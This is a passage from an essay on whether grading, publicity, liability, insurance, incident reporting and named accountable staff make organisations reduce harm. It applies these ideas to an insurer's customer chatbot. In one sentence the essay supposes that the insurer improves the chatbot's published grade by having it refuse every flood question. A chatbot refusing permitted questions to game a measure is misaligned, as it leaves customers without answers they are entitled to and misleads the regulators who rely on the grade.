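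Jin and Leslie (2019) concede in a reply that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation because it also accounts for the fall before 1998.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the cards probably did give restaurants a reason to want an A. But without the hospital figures, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Results from other cities are not encouraging. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a good score was a poor predictor of later cleanliness, and disputes over grades drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

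Publishing results encourages this kind of gaming because it makes a good score more valuable without making a clean kitchen any cheaper. By Jin and Leslie's estimates, an A was worth about $13,000 a year more than a B to an average restaurant. An owner with 89 points therefore had a strong reason to argue for one more, and an inspector who gave way avoided a quarrel. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that US health plans with published grades might chase the best grade even if its criteria didn't suit them. Providers can also choose easier cases. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because they affected which patients hospitals treated.

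### Naming the worst offenders

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a policy of issuing a press release whenever it fined an employer more than about $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first fine. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment to test how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

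The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after a press release about one workplace, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, while an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by about 48%. These nearby workplaces also had fewer injuries, which makes it less likely that employers had only improved their paperwork.

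Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is high because a release can influence every similar employer in the area, while an inspection mainly affects one. In a later talk, *Regulation by Shaming* (2022), Johnson puts the range of the effect at up to 50 km. The number of inspections depends on the assumptions, and in an earlier draft Johnson gave a deliberately cautious estimate of at least 40.

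Employers seem to have worried mostly about how their own workers would react. Compliance improved much more where unions were strong, and the American Economic Association reports no improvement where they were weak. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were robust. Publication therefore worked when it reached people who could put pressure on the employer.

OSHA's press-release policy was also harder to manipulate than a restaurant grade. A press release described violations that an inspector had already found, and OSHA had not announced the policy, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine of $39,000, just below the cutoff. If they knew the cutoff, they would have a reason to. Publicity may become less effective the longer a policy runs, as Johnson (2014) found in an early draft. A regulator can also stop publicising violations. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that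 OSHA stopped issuing enforcement press releases under the first Trump administration, though OSHA's *News Releases* page shows that it was naming employers again in 2026.

### Publishing an AI system's mistakes

Publicity has already led some AI vendors to improve their software. In 2018, *Gender Shades* named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ as companies whose software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in photographs. Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

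Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have improved if the first study had named them. Both rounds also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to similar faces. Still, falls of this size within about a year would be a surprising coincidence. There seems to be no comparable study of deployers.

A regulator could publish a grade for each insurer's chatbot, based on 1,500 conversations it picked at random. Suppose an A means three harmful answers or fewer. A chatbot that gave harmful answers in 0.2% of conversations would get an A only about 65% of the time. One with twice that rate would still get an A about 15% of the time, so customers comparing grades would be choosing partly on luck. Pooling a year of monthly samples, with a limit of 50 harmful answers in 18,000 conversations, would separate the two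 chatbots almost perfectly.

The insurer could also improve its grade by having the chatbot refuse every question about floods, so the regulator should publish the share of questions that each chatbot declines to answer. Customers who choose insurance by price might ignore even an accurate grade. Brokers and consumer groups could have more influence, much as unions did in Johnson's study.

### Making the deployer pay for harm

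Liability makes the deployer pay some of the losses that customers would otherwise bear, whether or not customers compare chatbots. In the earlier example, a $20,000 test prevented $120,000 of losses a year, and the insurer broke even if one in six affected customers made it compensate them. If half of them did, the test would save the insurer $60,000 in compensation. A dashboard that prevented no losses would save it nothing.

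The effect of liability varies widely. Some US states limited drivers' liability by adopting "no-fault" insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for most injuries. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that this increased road deaths. But *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on medical negligence, reports that most studies found no clear link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

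One likely reason for the difference is that injured patients seldom sue, and doctors' insurance premiums usually depend little on their own records. The insurer's customers may not sue either, because a customer who learns after a flood that the policy doesn't cover it may have forgotten what the chatbot said a year earlier.

The EU has made some liability claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively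 difficult to prove one. Avoiding tests so that there are no bad results to disclose will therefore protect a vendor less than before.

The directive has large gaps, though. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from relying on flood cover that doesn't exist. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so it applies to deployers chiefly when they sell the system under their own name or substantially modify it. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission, would have helped people sue deployers for negligence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

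### Do insurers reduce risk?

Liability insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose the insurer buys cover for its chatbot from another company, the underwriter, at a fixed premium. The underwriter then pays the customers' claims, so it would keep the $60,000 that the test saves. The insurer will pay for the test only if the underwriter cuts the premium by at least $20,000, a third of the saving.

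Cohen and Dehejia found evidence of this problem among drivers. When states made car insurance compulsory, more people had insurance and traffic deaths rose.

An underwriter can charge each customer according to its record. In US workers' compensation, a large employer's premium depends closely on its past claims. Moore and Viscusi, in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), estimated that considerably more American workers would die on the job without workers' compensation. This is probably the best evidence that insurance can make people safer, although it shows the effect of pricing, not of insurers' advice.

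A chatbot produces too few claims for this to work well. If half of the customers with losses claim, the underwriter will see about six claims a year without the test and three with it. But the untested chatbot would have three or fewer claims in about 15% of years by chance. The underwriter would need several years of claims or need to examine the chatbot itself.

Some insurers inspect what they insure. Hartford Steam Boiler has sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers since the nineteenth century. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often act as private regulators in this way. Abraham and Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), think such cases are uncommon, partly because an insurer that pays to find out what makes its customers safer can't stop competitors from using the findings. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*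 (2010), Baker and Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell directors' liability insurance and found that the insurers did very little to improve companies' behaviour.

Insurers can also reward the wrong measure. Cyber-insurers often require phishing training, which made very little difference in the San Diego trial. An insurer covering AI risks would repeat the mistake if it gave a discount for having a monitoring tool without asking whether anyone used it.

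The market for AI insurance is still young. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, so the system must be measured before the policy begins. Other insurers are withdrawing, and since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the US industry, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

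An insurance exclusion could encourage testing, because the deployer would have to pay for its own mistakes, but it could also leave customers with nothing if the deployer is too small to pay. There don't yet seem to be any published data on whether insured AI systems fail less often than uninsured ones.

### Reporting serious incidents

Courts and underwriters can respond only to harm that somebody has noticed. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers that discover such an incident must tell the provider and the authorities.

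These duties will have little practical effect for some time. The EU has postponed its rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Vendors of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Neither duty would normally cover a chatbot's false statement about a flood policy.

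A simple count of reports, like England's infection counts, would make the companies that look hardest for incidents seem the most dangerous. The authorities could avoid this by penalising companies more heavily for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself, and by checking a random sample of logs from companies that have reported nothing. It is too early to know whether the EU's rules will make AI systems safer.

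### Giving someone the job

A deployer can also change who is responsible. The best evidence on this comes from *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), in which Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied programmes to increase diversity among managers. They combined federal workforce data on 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace adopted which programmes. This let them compare the same workplace before and after a change.

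Training and performance appraisals meant to reduce managers' bias were the least effective at increasing the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible, by adopting an affirmative action plan with goals, appointing diversity staff or setting up a committee to oversee progress. Training and appraisals also worked better at workplaces that had made someone responsible.

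A workplace may appoint diversity staff when its leaders have already decided to change, so some of the gain might have happened anyway. But leaders who pay for training presumably want to look committed too, and training achieved much less. A diversity officer can see each year whether the number of women in management has risen and has to explain it if it hasn't, while a trainer only has to hold the course.

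The insurer could do the equivalent by having the head of claims decide whether the chatbot goes live. The head of claims would see the test results, could stop the release if the chatbot missed a threshold fixed in advance, and would be accountable to the board for any harmful answers after release. An executive could overrule the decision only in writing. If the head of claims could advise but not stop the release, the role might do little more than identify someone to blame.

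No published study appears to have measured whether AI deployers release fewer faulty systems when someone on staff has the authority to stop a release. A company with many AI products could find out by introducing the role in some departments a year before others and comparing the number of harmful answers. Outsiders could check how often that person has stopped a release. If one release in ten deserved to be stopped, the chance that none of 30 did would be about 4%. If an insurer's head of claims had approved 30 releases in a row, that would therefore suggest that some should have been stopped, unless the insurer could show that its systems were unusually good.

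### When a ritual takes over the work

Organisations sometimes adopt a policy for show and later come to follow it, which sociologists call *recoupling*. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method under outside pressure. Its established officials distrusted the method and kept dividing the money by their own judgement.

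Even to pretend to use the method, the officials needed people who could do the calculations, so the agency hired staff with the right training. Many of the recruits believed in the method, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use it to set the budget.

Something similar could happen at the insurer. If it hires an engineer to produce test reports for the appendix, the engineer may soon ask why nobody acts on them, but may also give up and leave. Tilcsik studied a single agency while one generation of officials was replacing another, so the same change might take a long time at a company with stable management.

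Recoupling also helps only if the policy is good. The development charity counted beneficiaries to reassure donors, but its Asian office took the counting seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues report that outside consultants found the office copying old projects to gain "a few thousand additional beneficiaries". It also avoided campaigning for policy changes, because the beneficiaries were hard to count and the results would come too late for the charity's plan.

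In an earlier paper on the case, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2018) called this *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual*. They recommend telling staff when a measure is mostly for show. That might have protected the charity's projects, but donors who found out would have been less impressed by the figures.

A better solution is to choose a measure worth taking seriously. If the insurer's board asked each team how many tests it had run, a conscientious team could write thousands of easy questions and neglect the difficult ones about floods, and a more diligent team would waste more time this way.

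### Keeping the goal and changing the method

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compares four multinational companies that all carried out their social and environmental policies but got very different results. The study draws on 81 interviews and 70 documents, and calls the companies SouthMining, WaterCo, NorthMining and TobaCo. The researchers asked whether both the managers and the intended beneficiaries thought each of 13 projects had worked. In three projects the managers thought it had but the beneficiaries disagreed, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

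SouthMining and WaterCo mostly achieved what they intended. Their local managers found out what was happening around each site and changed the company's practices to suit. NorthMining and TobaCo collected information centrally and used it to make every site do the same thing. The interviews reflect the difference:

| Interviewees who mentioned that | SouthMining | WaterCo | NorthMining | TobaCo |
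|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-level managers played a critical part | 8 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Social responsibility increases profits | 7 of 23 | 5 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Social responsibility reduces risks | 2 of 23 | 2 of 22 | 10 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

All four companies named regulation as the outside pressure that affected them most, so different pressures are unlikely to explain the differences between them. The last two rows resemble what Crilly and colleagues found among companies that faked their policies, whose executives also saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. But these are only four companies, and a tobacco company may find it harder to benefit the public than a water company does, however it organises the work. Managers may also have become more confident about profits after their projects succeeded.

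Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out that the successful approach is harder for outsiders to evaluate. An auditor can check whether 50 sites follow the same procedure more easily than whether 50 different procedures each suit their site. This seems to conflict with the case for independent audits and fixed thresholds. The conflict is smaller if the company sets the result it wants and lets staff vary how they achieve it. Michigan's intensive-care units, for example, all reported their infection rates.

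An insurer with separate chatbots for home and travel insurance could set the same limit on harmful answers for both. The home team might test its chatbot mostly with questions about floods and subsidence, and the travel team with questions about cancelled flights and existing illnesses. Each team could rewrite its questions whenever customers began asking about something new. An examiner would struggle to compare the two sets of questions, but could still compare how often each chatbot gave harmful answers in live use.
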